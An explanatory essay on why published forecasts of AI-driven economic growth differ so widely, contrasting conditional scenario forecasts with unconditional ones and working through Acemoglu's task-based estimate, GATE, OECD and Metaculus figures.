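# Conditional and Unconditional Forecasts in the Dispute over AI and Explosive Economic Growth

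## Two kinds of forecast about AI and growth

Economists and AI researchers have published estimates of how much AI will add to economic growth over roughly the next ten years that differ by a factor of several hundred. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gives one of the lowest in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), where he argues that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The highest comes from GATE, a simulation model from the research organization Epoch AI, in which world output grows by about 30% a year by 2035 under the default settings. Both appear in a table of fourteen estimates that the economist Tom Cunningham compiled in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025).

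The two numbers may be compatible, although they appear to contradict each other. Acemoglu asks how AI of roughly present ability will affect productivity, while the GATE simulation assumes that AI can eventually do every task, so someone could accept both answers. It is harder to determine how much of the wider dispute comes from this difference, and doing so requires some vocabulary.

### What the numbers measure

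Gross domestic product (GDP) is the usual measure of a country's output. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, in *Gross domestic product (GDP)*, defines it as the value of the final goods and services produced within the United States. Counting only final goods and services avoids double counting. For example, the flour a baker buys is not counted separately, because the price of the bread already includes it. Gross world product (GWP) is the same sum for the whole world. Growth forecasts normally refer to real growth, which is growth adjusted for inflation.

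Many economists instead forecast total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to the combined amount of labor and capital used. In *What's the difference between Labor Productivity and Total Factor Productivity?*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics illustrates TFP with three firms that dig trenches. At the first, ten people with hand tools dig a mile a day. At the second, two people with an excavator also dig a mile a day, so output per worker is five times as high. But the excavator costs as much as eight more employees, so the two firms use the same total inputs and have the same TFP. The third firm also has two people and an excavator but digs a mile and a half a day, so its TFP is 50% higher.

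Acemoglu's figure is for US TFP and GATE's is for GWP, so the comparison is inexact. But the choice between TFP and output per worker explains little of the gap. When TFP rises, firms usually invest more, so output per worker rises further than TFP does. In OECD estimates that Cunningham summarizes, a TFP gain of 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year goes with a labor productivity gain of 0.4 to 0.9 points. Switching from TFP to labor productivity therefore multiplies a figure by about one and a half.

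Mixing up time periods causes larger errors. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers on the same range of forecasts, gives the gap between Acemoglu's estimate and economist Anton Korinek's 18% growth scenario as "25-fold". That ratio divides 18%, an annual rate, by 0.71%, an earlier version of Acemoglu's ceiling, which is a ten-year total. Using annual rates for both, the ratio is about 250.

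The growth that AI adds also has to be measured against a baseline. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the typical official or private forecast of US growth at 2.0% a year in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. If AI lifts growth from 2% to 3%, it adds one percentage point. GATE's 30% is a total growth rate. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, so relative to that history the extra growth is about 27 percentage points, rather than the 30 in Cunningham's table.

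Growth compounds, because each year's increase is a percentage of an economy that the previous year already enlarged. At a growth rate *g*, an economy doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years:

| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 35 years | 1.22 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.59 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 |

After ten years of 30% growth, the economy would be more than eleven times as large as after ten years of 2% growth. If output rose only as much as productivity, the economy at Acemoglu's upper bound would be two-thirds of one percent larger than it would have been without AI.

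### Explosive growth, AGI and full automation

Explosive growth usually means that world output grows by about 30% a year or more. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, set the threshold at more than 30%. For comparison, output per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, used a stricter definition, under which gross world product in a given year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries from disasters. If a disaster cut output from 100 to 70 and output rose to 95 the next year, it would have grown by 36% but still be below its earlier level.

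Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, broadly, AI that can do most or all of the work people can do. Authors disagree about how much is enough. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, require AI that can perform all tasks humans can. Karger and colleagues mean systems that outperform the vast majority of current workers, especially white-collar workers whose jobs are not very physical. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several definitions, including one common in forecasting that requires AI capable of "most economically valuable work" at or above human level. An AI that could do all office work but no plumbing would come close to meeting Karger and colleagues' definition and would fail Korinek and Suh's.

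All of these definitions concern what AI can do. Full automation, in the strict sense, means that machines actually perform all tasks, or all the economically important ones. Getting from capability to full automation requires diffusion, the spread of a technology's use through the economy, which can take a long time. For example, software may be able to read medical scans as well as a radiologist for years before hospitals, insurers and regulators let it do so routinely.

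Writers on AI and growth do not always distinguish what AI can do from what it is used to do. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) use "full automation" to mean the point at which AI systems could perform any labor task, and explain in a footnote that the systems need not actually be performing them all. Similarly, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes a threshold, common in forecasting and risk work, of AI that could automate more than 90% of the economic roles of 2025, whether or not it has been adopted. AI could cross that threshold with little change in GDP.

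### Forecasts with and without an "if"

An unconditional forecast is what a person expects overall, with every possible course of AI progress weighted by its probability. A conditional forecast is what the person expects if a stated condition holds. The condition is often a scenario, which describes one course AI progress could take. Karger and colleagues asked the same respondents first for their "all-things-considered" forecasts of US growth, then for forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

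The two answers can differ without being inconsistent. Suppose an office worker expects a 3% raise if her firm wins a large contract and 1.5% if it doesn't, and she gives the firm a one-in-three chance of winning. Overall, she expects a 2% raise. Without changing her mind, she could answer 3% when asked what she will get if the firm wins and 2% when asked what raise she expects. A colleague who heard only the two numbers, without the questions, might well think they came from people who disagreed.

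A third kind of claim, common in the economics literature, is the fixed-capability estimate. It assumes that AI's abilities stay at about their present level and works out the economic effect, typically by adding up the savings on each task AI can already help with. The estimate depends on that assumption, but it is easy to misread as an unconditional forecast because it is stated as "AI will add so many points a year", with no "if". The dispute therefore doesn't divide neatly into economists who forecast what will happen and growth modelers who forecast what would happen given AGI.

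That sorting is wrong about many of the economists, whose figures are also conditional because they assume that AI stays much as it is. Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani of Goldman Sachs estimated in 2023 that AI could add about 1.5 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. According to Cunningham, they assumed AI that can complete tasks up to level 4 on a seven-point scale of difficulty, and they left out outdoor and physical jobs. A second condition is that the ten years their estimate covers begin only after businesses have widely adopted the technology. Economists at the International Monetary Fund stopped their estimate for Europe at five years because their framework does not capture longer-term, transformational effects.

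A fixed-capability estimate can also serve as an unconditional forecast if its author believes that AI will not improve much within the period, or that the improvements will barely affect output by its end. Acemoglu may well believe this, since Karger and colleagues describe his figure as resting on what he considers realistic near-term adoption. But the belief needs a separate argument, because the task-by-task arithmetic does not justify it.

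At the other end of the range, the condition is explicit. Epoch AI tells users of GATE that the model's outputs are "conditional forecasts" that depend on many assumptions, not Epoch's own forecasts. The launch post for Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) states one of these assumptions, that any task becomes automatable once enough computing power and innovation accumulate. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, who started the project, as saying that he does not personally predict average US growth of 30% over the next ten years, even though the model gives that result for some reasonable settings, because his own timelines for such growth are longer. Like the office worker's, his position combines a high number if the condition holds with a lower one overall.

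So neither extreme of the published range is, as it stands, anybody's overall expectation of growth. The distribution of the estimates also suggests that the authors were answering different questions. Of the fourteen estimates in Cunningham's table, twelve are at 2.8 points a year or below. The other two, at 18 and 30, both assume that AI can eventually do all human tasks. Fourteen estimates are not many, but if the authors had all been answering the same question, we would expect some of the estimates to fall in the middle.

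*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a growth forecast can change when only its conditions change. The researchers ran one economic model three times, varying the inputs for AI's abilities, its spread, its effect on each task, and how easily displaced workers find new jobs. In their modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to GDP growth by 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and GDP grows by 15% a year. They don't call any of the scenarios a prediction or assign them probabilities, so anyone who quotes the 15% as their forecast is adding a probability they declined to give.

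### The question to settle

That exercise shows that different conditions *can* produce a gap of this size, but not that they produce the actual one, because three runs of one team's model involve no disagreement about economics. Testing that would require asking people on both sides to forecast growth under the same condition. For example, Acemoglu and the GATE modelers could all assume that by 2030 AI will be able to do nearly all human work at no more than the cost of a human worker. Any reduction in the gap between their growth figures would indicate how much of it came from their different conditions.

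If nearly all of the disagreement disappeared, the dispute would be about how capable AI will become and when. If a large gap remained, the dispute would also be about economics, such as how quickly firms adopt the available AI or how much the few tasks that still need people hold back everything else. Informed people disagree about which is the case. Karger and colleagues say Cunningham believes the disagreement is mainly about AI's capabilities, and they interpret their own survey as evidence against that view.

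The distinction matters to a government planning a budget. An extra percentage point of annual growth for ten years makes an economy about 10% larger, and tax revenue rises by the same proportion if taxes take a constant share of GDP. An extra 0.07 points makes both less than 1% larger. A finance ministry that uses a fixed-capability estimate as its baseline treats the chance of much more capable AI as zero, while one that uses a figure from GATE treats the model's assumptions as certain. The ministry needs an unconditional forecast for its baseline and can use conditional ones for contingency plans.

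AI Frontiers describes the risks of planning for the wrong forecast. A state that borrows against an AI boom that never arrives risks a debt crisis. If it plans for modest change and AI transforms the economy instead, its unemployment and retraining systems may be far too small. The same commentary puts the gap between the forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035, more than ten years of current world output. A treasury should not use that figure to measure its own uncertainty, because it comes partly from applying world growth rates to US GDP and treats estimates with quite different conditions as competing forecasts of the same outcome.

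Even a correct growth forecast would not be enough to predict government revenue. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, labor's share of income falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, so the revenue of a government that relies mostly on taxing wages could grow much more slowly than the surging economy.

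## How scenario forecasts add up to an overall forecast

A finance ministry that wants one growth figure for its baseline has to combine its forecasts for different scenarios. To do so, it multiplies the growth it expects in each scenario by the probability of that scenario, and adds up the results. Probability theorists call this rule the law of total expectation. With two scenarios, one in which AGI arrives and one in which it doesn't, the rule is:

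E[*g*] = *p* × E[*g* | AGI] + (1 − *p*) × E[*g* | no AGI]

Here *g* is the growth rate, *p* is the probability that AGI arrives, E stands for an average weighted by probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Each additional scenario adds a term. The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility.

Suppose Ana and Ben agree that the economy will grow by 20% a year over the next ten years if AGI arrives at the start of the decade, and by 2% a year if it doesn't. Ana puts the probability of AGI at 0.1, so she expects growth of 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8% a year. Ben puts it at 0.8, so he expects 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 2 = 16.4% a year. They agree about the economics, so the whole gap of 12.6 percentage points comes from the different probabilities they assign to AGI.

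Ana "expects" 3.8% growth in the technical sense. She thinks growth will be either 2% or 20%, and 3.8% is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. She doesn't think growth will actually be close to 3.8%.

### Mean and median

That average is the mean of Ana's forecast. Many surveys and forecasting sites instead report the median, the value that growth is equally likely to be above or below. Ana's median is 2%, because she gives 2% growth a probability of 0.9. Ben's is 20%. Their medians therefore differ by 18 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for their means.

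The median stays at 2% for anyone who thinks AGI less likely than not, then jumps:

| Probability of AGI | Mean growth | Median growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 9.2% | 2% |
| 0.49 | 10.8% | 2% |
| 0.51 | 11.2% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 16.4% | 20% |

A forecaster who rules AGI out and one who gives it a 40% chance both have a median forecast of 2%, though their means differ by more than seven points. Two forecasters who give AGI a 49% and a 51% chance hold almost the same view, but their medians are 18 points apart. Even forecasters who agree on everything can end up in a dispute if they report different statistics. If both give AGI a 40% chance, the one who reports her mean will publish 9.2% and the one who reports his median will publish 2%.

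In practice, nobody is sure that growth without AGI would be exactly 2%. Suppose Ana thinks that without AGI any rate from 1% to 3% is equally likely. Her median then rises to 2.1%. At *p* = 0.4 it would be 2.7%. But as long as *p* is below one half, the median stays between 1% and 3%, and it would be the same whether growth under AGI were 10% or 100%.

Neither statistic suits every purpose, and forecasters often don't know which one they are supposed to give. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams, whose examples include GDP growth. They complain that users sometimes presume a forecast is a mean, although the people requesting it ask only for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Some forecasters may then report means and others medians.

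The method of scoring matters for the same reason. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily forecasts of a very volatile asset. Each day, a "statistician" who knew the process behind the asset's value gave its true mean as the forecast, while a "pessimist" always forecast 0.05. The statistician had the lower average squared error (5.07 to 7.61), but the pessimist had the lower average absolute error (0.96 to 0.97). Forecasters minimize their expected squared error by giving the mean and their expected absolute error by giving the median, which in this case was less than half the mean. Similarly, by Ana's own beliefs, her expected absolute error is 1.8 points if she answers 2% and 3.24 if she answers 3.8%, but 3.8% has the lower expected squared error.

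A survey adds another median, taken across people. The 2.5% growth forecast that Karger and colleagues report is the answer of the median respondent in each group. The law of total expectation holds for one person's means, and it can fail for the medians of a group. Suppose three people all expect 2% growth without AGI:

| | Probability of AGI | Growth if AGI arrives | Overall growth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
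| First person | 0.1 | 30% | 4.8% |
| Second person | 0.5 | 6% | 4.0% |
| Third person | 0.8 | 10% | 8.4% |
| Median | 0.5 | 10% | 4.8% |

Putting the median probability and the median conditional growth forecast into the formula gives 6%, but the median overall forecast is 4.8%. So we shouldn't expect to reproduce a survey's overall forecast by, for example, multiplying the median growth forecast under rapid AI progress by the 14% chance that economists gave that scenario, according to Karger and colleagues.

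### Arrival partway through the decade

In Ana and Ben's example, AGI arrives on the first day of the decade. If it arrived halfway through instead, the economy would grow by 2% a year for five years and by 20% a year for the next five. Growth would average about 10.6% a year over the decade, because √(1.02 × 1.20) ≈ 1.106, but would still be 20% a year at the end.

| AGI arrives after | Average growth over ten years | Growth in year ten | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
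| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 years | 20% | 20% | 6.19 |
| 2 years | 16.2% | 20% | 4.47 |
| 5 years | 10.6% | 20% | 2.75 |
| 8 years | 5.4% | 20% | 1.69 |

"Growth of 20% a year by 2035" and "average growth of 5.4% a year to 2035" can therefore describe the same path. This matters when comparing GATE with estimates that spread a total gain evenly over ten years, because GATE's 30% is the growth rate that its simulated economy reaches by 2035.

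Timing also lowers the overall forecast. Suppose Ana still gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving this decade, but thinks it is equally likely to come at the start of any of the ten years. Her forecast for average growth over the decade if AGI arrives falls from 20% to about 11.7%, which lowers her overall forecast from 3.8% to about 3.0%.

### Growth rates and output levels

Ana can average her scenarios in two ways, which give different answers. She can average the growth rates, as the formula above does, and get 3.8% a year. Or she can average the size of the economy at the end of the decade and work out what steady growth rate would produce it. The economy grows to 6.19 times its original size if AGI arrives at the start of the decade, and to 1.22 times without AGI. The weighted average is 0.1 × 6.19 + 0.9 × 1.22 = 1.72, which corresponds to growth of about 5.55% a year.

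The second answer is higher because growth compounds. The AGI scenario has a 10% probability but contributes 36% of the expected output. The difference between the two answers is much larger over thirty years. On the same assumptions, Ana's average growth rate is still 3.8%, but her expected output corresponds to growth of 11.4% a year.

Averaging growth rates across scenarios and averaging output levels both give correct means, but of different quantities. A treasury that wants to know the expected size of the tax base in 2036 needs the average of output levels. Medians avoid the need to choose, because the path with the median growth rate also leads to the median level of output.

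### Uncertain arrival dates and smooth curves

Over longer periods, forecasters are unsure whether and when AGI will arrive. Carla is certain that it will arrive and that growth will then jump from 2% to 20%. She thinks it is equally likely to arrive at the start of any of the twenty years from 2031 to 2050. Her mean growth forecast for a given year, in percent, is 2 + 18 × *F*, where *F* is the probability that AGI has arrived by then. That comes to 2.9% for 2031, 11% for 2040 and 20% for 2050.

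On a chart, those means form a steady ramp, though Carla is sure that growth will never follow one. In every future she considers possible, the growth rate stays constant, jumps once and then stays constant again, and it is never 11%. Averaging the forecasts of twenty people who were each certain of a different arrival year would produce the same ramp, and all twenty would reject it as a description of the future.

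A real example comes from Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts from thousands of people. In Beck (2022), *What will world real GDP growth per capita be in the following years?*, forecasters predicted the growth rate of world output per person for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. In November 2025, a list of related forecasts beside Beck's companion question, *What will productivity be in the United States in the following years?* (2022), showed 2.73% for 2025 and 4.48% for 2032. A line through those two points looks like a prediction that growth will gradually accelerate.

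Metaculus summarized comments from nearly twenty forecasters, whom it selected from the most accurate 2% of its users. For 2032, their most common forecast was "business as usual". Some considered stagnation after wars or pandemics, and others expected AI to transform the world economy. By 2052 they saw potential for a "light take-off". A figure of 4.48% could easily fall between these quite different futures without describing what any of the forecasters expected to happen.

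Unlike Carla's ramp, the Metaculus curve is based on the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. A small chance of very fast growth raises a median less than a mean, so a curve of means would probably be higher. Metaculus also treats each year as a separate question, so the answers for 2032 and 2052 need not fit together into one path.

Another pair of Metaculus forecasts shows how much a forecast for a single year can leave out. In November 2025, the forecast for Barnett (2020), *What will the world real GDP growth rate be in 2030?*, was 3.79%, and the forecast for a related question, about the fastest growth in any single year of this century, was 11.2%. By June 2026 they were 4.39% and 11.3%. The two forecasts are consistent because the second question covers a boom in any year of the century. Carla, for example, is certain that growth will reach 20% in the fastest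 year, but her mean for 2035 is only 6.5% because the boom may come in a different year.

The Metaculus summary may present a late-century growth rate as an average for the whole century. It reports that some forecasters calculated compound annual growth as high as 40% through 2122, and a 78,000-fold increase in output per person. But a hundred years of 40% growth would multiply output per person by about 400 trillion. A 78,000-fold increase over a century requires average growth of about 12% a year, which could come from roughly seventy years at 2% followed by thirty at 40%.

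### Working backwards from one number

Suppose a forecaster publishes only an overall mean of 3.8% a year, and we know that she expects 2% without AGI. The formula then tells us that *p* × (growth with AGI − 2) = 1.8. Many pairs of beliefs fit:

| Probability of AGI | Growth if AGI arrives |
| --- | --- |
| 90% | 4% |
| 45% | 6% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 6% | 32% |

The forecaster in the top row thinks AGI is nearly certain but will only double the growth rate, while the one in the bottom row thinks AGI is very unlikely but would cause explosive growth. They disagree about both AI and economics, yet they publish the same overall forecast. We often don't know the no-AGI growth rate either, which leaves one equation with three unknowns.

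The inference is less reliable if we don't know whether the overall forecast is a mean or a median. Suppose a forecaster predicts 2.5% growth overall, expects 30% growth with AGI, and thinks any rate from 1% to 3% is equally likely without it. Her probability of AGI must be about 1.8% if the 2.5% is a mean, but 33% if it is a median.

If we also know *p*, we can solve for growth with AGI, but when *p* is small, small errors in the inputs cause large errors in the result. At *p* = 0.1, increasing the overall forecast from 3.8% to 4.0% raises the implied growth with AGI from 20% to 22%.

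Metaculus forecasts can be used to attempt a similar calculation with probabilities. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *If human-level artificial intelligence is developed* (2020) gave a 58% chance that world output would grow by 30% or more in at least one of the 15 years after such AI arrives. On a related question, the median forecast for the first year in which world output exceeds 130% of its earlier peak was 2055. If explosive growth requires human-level AI, and human-level AI that arrives by 2055 has about a 58% chance of leading to it by then, these forecasts imply roughly an 86% chance of human-level AI by 2055 (0.50 ÷ 0.58).

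That result is fragile because different people answered the two questions, and combining answers from different groups can give an implied probability that nobody holds. Forecasters on the date question also gave about a one-in-four chance of such a year by the end of 2035. But the 43 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Bryan Caplan win his bet* (2024), which concerns an economist's bet that no such year will come before 2043, put the chance of one by then at only 15%. The chance can't be lower over a longer period, so at least one group must be wrong.

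Asking the same people for each part is safer. Metaculus has a format for this called the conditional pair, in which users forecast an event twice, first assuming that another event happens and then assuming that it doesn't. Both events must be yes-or-no questions, so a pair could cover whether growth passes 10% if AGI arrives by 2035, but not how fast the economy would grow. To forecast the growth rate, a survey has to collect each person's *p* and their growth forecast for each scenario. Those answers are also needed to calculate how much of a group's disagreement comes from *p* and how much comes from the growth forecasts.

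## What economists' ten-year estimates assume about AI

Most economists who have published a ten-year estimate give a single number, and their assumptions about AI are in the inputs. They give neither a probability of AGI nor a growth forecast for a world that has it. Acemoglu's estimate is the easiest to break down because it is the product of four percentages, and other economists have since recalculated it using their own percentages.

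### Acemoglu's calculation

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* relies on a version of what economists call Hulten's theorem. When an activity becomes cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by the proportional saving multiplied by that activity's share of the economy. If haircuts make up 1% of the economy and become 10% cheaper to provide, TFP rises by 0.1%. To apply this to AI, Acemoglu needs to know how much of the economy AI will affect and how much it will save there. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator, sets out his four inputs:

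1. Tasks exposed to AI, meaning those it could do or greatly speed up, account for about 20% of GDP. Acemoglu draws here on Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who rated in *GPTs are GPTs* which tasks the language models of early 2023 could help people finish in half the time or less.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those tasks, which leaves 4.6% of GDP. The 23% comes from *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), a study of computer vision by Svanberg and colleagues.
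3. On these tasks, AI cuts labor costs by 27%, the average of the results of two studies. Noy and Zhang (2023) found that ChatGPT cut the time professionals spent on writing tasks by 40%. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, found that customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour.
4. Labor makes up 53.5% of the cost of exposed tasks, so a 27% saving on labor lowers their total cost by 14.4%.

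The product is 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066, a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years.

Acemoglu treats this figure as an upper limit, because most studies of AI and productivity look at easy, well-defined tasks. He expects smaller savings on hard ones, such as diagnosing a patient with unusual symptoms, and allowing for them lowers his estimate to about 0.55%. *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he still stood by that estimate in June 2026. Acemoglu puts the gain in GDP at 1% to 1.5%, including the effect of extra investment.

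### Which inputs hold AI fixed

The first three inputs depend on what AI can do and what it costs, and all three are based on AI from about 2023 or earlier. Eloundou and colleagues rated tasks against the models of that time, and the tools in the two productivity studies used models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

The 23% is also based on costs at the time of the study. Svanberg and colleagues calculated it for visual tasks such as checking products for defects, and Acemoglu applies it to office work and to the whole of the next ten years. His calculation therefore gives firms ten years to adopt AI but assumes that developers won't make it cheaper or better in that time.

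The calculator also lists the inputs of two economists who think Acemoglu's are too low. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with 60% of GDP exposed, half of the exposed tasks profitable to automate, savings of 40% and a labor share of 57%. Substituting their values into Acemoglu's calculation gives:

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
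| --- | --- |
| None | 0.66% |
| Labor share of 57% | 0.71% |
| Savings of 40% | 0.98% |
| 50% of exposed tasks profitable | 1.44% |
| 60% of GDP exposed | 1.99% |
| All four | 6.84% |

No single change to the inputs more than triples the result, but together the changes multiply it by ten. Two economists could therefore find each of the other's inputs fairly reasonable and still publish very different estimates.

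Korinek and colleagues vary similar inputs to represent better AI. In their modest scenario, AI affects 20% of tasks, firms use it in 20% of cases, and TFP rises by 0.7% over six years. In their extreme scenario, AI affects half of all tasks, firms use it in 60% of cases, and it more than doubles productivity wherever they use it. TFP then rises by 13.4% over the same period. Acemoglu's estimate is close to their modest scenario, so it can be read as the bottom of a range whose top is about twenty times as high. Where the result falls in that range depends mostly on how good AI gets and how widely firms use it.

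However, no choice of inputs would take Acemoglu's formula to GATE's 30% a year. Even if AI eliminated the labor cost of every task in the economy, the formula would give a gain of 53.5%, or 4.4% a year for ten years. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so this isn't a serious estimate of what such AI would do. The rest of the gap has to come from effects that the formula leaves out, such as an economy reinvesting its extra output in more AI.

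### Better AI, adoption and research in the other estimates

Goldman Sachs's headline estimate of 1.5 points a year also assumes a fixed level of AI ability, though a higher one than Acemoglu's. Briggs and Kodnani repeated the calculation for weaker and stronger AI and for slower and faster adoption, and got results from about 0.3 to 3 points.

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, published ranges of estimates in 2024 and 2025. Conversable Economist (2026), an economics blog, quotes the later report. With slow adoption, AI adds 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth. With "fast adoption (as in mobile phones) and expanded AI capabilities", it adds as much as 1.3 points. Labor productivity in the G7 countries grew by 0.6% a year from 2014 to 2023. The top scenario changes both adoption and capabilities, so these figures don't show how much of the extra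 growth comes from better AI.

The OECD's latest estimate, from December 2026, is narrower: AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The estimate starts from current adoption and assumes that people will use AI more widely and intensively.

Aghion and Bunel's second method avoids listing tasks. They estimate that if AI raised productivity as much as electricity did in the 1920s or information technology did around 2000, it would add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth. This allows for some improvement in AI, because electric motors and computers also improved while businesses were adopting them. But it rules out an effect much larger than those two technologies had, and modelers of explosive growth dispute that assumption.

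Task-based estimates add up savings on work that people already do, so they leave out what AI might contribute to research. They count the time a chemist saves by writing her reports 40% faster, but not the value to users of a better battery that AI helps her find. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge this omission in their own task-based estimate. Acemoglu thinks it makes little difference within ten years. He told the magazine MoneyWeek that anyone who expects a bigger effect must find larger savings, explain why AI will affect more workers, or argue that it will do something revolutionary "like cure all cancer".

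### AI as a one-time gain

Cunningham observes that most of the estimates he collected treat AI as a one-time shock. An economist works out how much more productive the economy will be once businesses have adopted a given set of AI tools, then spreads that gain over the years adoption takes. These estimates assume that AI adds nothing more to growth after adoption is complete.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projected in 2025 that AI would make GDP 1.5% larger in 2035 than it would otherwise be. The gain grows to almost 3% in 2055 and reaches 3.7% twenty years after that. In this projection, AI's boost to annual growth is largest in the early 2030s and eventually falls below 0.04 percentage points.

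Treating AI this way makes a large difference even without AGI or accelerating progress. Suppose developers released a new generation of AI every year, each worth as much as the one Acemoglu measured and taking ten years to spread. In the first year, AI would add 0.066 percentage points to growth. By the tenth year, ten generations would be spreading at once, together adding 0.66 points. The total gain over the decade would be about 3.6%, more than five times his ceiling.

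### Forecasts or the value of present AI?

Acemoglu presents his figure as a forecast, though a very uncertain one. "These are just guesses," he said in remarks that Business Today (2025) reported, adding that the basis of his "prediction" still held. He made a similar claim about jobs in a July 2026 essay, which appeared in Chinese as 虎嗅网's *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026), where he put the share of work that AI can take over completely in the next ten years at less than 5%.

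He told MoneyWeek in early 2025 that his forecast assumes AI will keep improving at the pace of the previous two years and that general intelligence won't arrive (Partridge, *No need to run from the robots*). If industry insiders were right that general intelligence was two or three years away, he said, his figures would be "massive underestimates".

This condition allows for more progress than his arithmetic does. If AI kept developing at the pace of 2023 and 2024, it could do more tasks each year at lower cost, but his inputs are fixed. He defended one of these inputs as a forecast in the same interview, saying he expects manual work such as construction and cleaning to be unaffected because robots flexible enough to do it are at least ten years away. He gave no comparable reason to think AI would stop improving at office work, and argued instead that cost would slow its adoption.

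Acemoglu told MoneyWeek that respected people in the industry put the chance of AGI within five to ten years at 10% to 20%. He called even that an overestimate and said he didn't think AGI was achievable in that time. His view had changed little by 2026. In April he rejected predictions by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that automation would be widespread within a few years (Hemmadi, 2026, *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects*). In June he told Fortune that huge productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI", and Lichtenberg describes him as skeptical that AGI is close.

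Acemoglu therefore does supply the separate belief that a fixed-capability estimate needs before it can serve as a forecast. Whether that belief is strong enough depends on whether the forecast is meant as a median or a mean. If he thinks AGI is less likely than not, his figure can be a reasonable median. For it to be a reasonable mean, the probability of AGI has to be very close to zero. In the earlier example, AGI arrives halfway through the decade and growth averages 10.6% a year instead of 2%. A 1% chance of that outcome adds 0.086 percentage points a year to the mean, more than the 0.066 points in his entire estimate. A 10% chance, the low end of the range he rejected, adds 0.86 points.

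He could avoid this conclusion by arguing that AGI would raise growth much less than in the example. But his remark about massive underestimates suggests he thinks the effect would be large.

The other estimates are harder to classify. Penn Wharton states its figures as projections of what AI will do, and Aghion and Bunel also write about what to expect over the next decade. The Goldman Sachs estimate covers ten years with no fixed start date, so it isn't a forecast for any particular decade. The OECD's 2025 figures are scenarios without probabilities, so they aren't an overall forecast either.

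### Why hold AI fixed?

The best reason to leave future AI out of these estimates is that economists can measure what existing AI does. Noy and Zhang gave ChatGPT to some professionals and not others, then compared the results. Nobody can run that experiment with the AI of 2032. To include it, an economist has to guess which tasks it will do, how reliably and at what price, and the earlier table shows how quickly such guesses multiply. Leaving future AI out is correct if the purpose is to find out what present AI is worth.

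But Acemoglu's inputs are less firmly grounded than this defense suggests. The 23% measures something else, and the 27% is an average of very different results, 40% and 14%, from two kinds of work. Using only the 40% would give an estimate of about 0.98%, and using only the 14% would give about 0.34%.

A second defense is that even if AI improves a great deal, businesses may adopt it so slowly that output in 2035 is about what it would have been without the improvement. Acemoglu's July 2026 essay gives the example of Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers got almost nothing from the technology for the next twenty years because of corporate takeovers, poor choices of market and compatibility problems.

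He now makes this argument while thinking fairly highly of the technology. In August 2026 he praised how AI does mathematical proofs and said that only someone with their "head in the sand" could still call it a stochastic parrot, meaning a program that strings together plausible words. But *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that he saw little evidence of wide adoption outside coding. The OECD's December figures are consistent with that. Xinhua reports that fewer than 10% of people use AI every day at work, and that most firms that have adopted it have yet to reorganize around it.

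If the estimate is low because adoption is slow, it could still be right even if AI improves a lot. It would then depend on a claim about how businesses behave, which enters the arithmetic only through the 23%. Dictation software is also weak evidence about AI that can do a whole job, since a firm has to rearrange less of its work to replace an entire task than to speed up part of one.

### Official and professional baselines

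Official bodies and professional forecasters also publish growth forecasts that are not about AI in particular. These are meant to be unconditional, since nobody tells the forecasters what to assume about AI.

| Forecast | Economy and period | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OECD, December 2026 | World, 2026 to 2028 | 3.2%, 3.3%, 3.3% |
| OECD, December 2026 | United States, 2026 to 2028 | 2.5%, 2.4%, 2.2% |
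| Survey of Professional Forecasters, third quarter of 2026 | United States, 2026 to 2029 | 2.1% to 2.4% |
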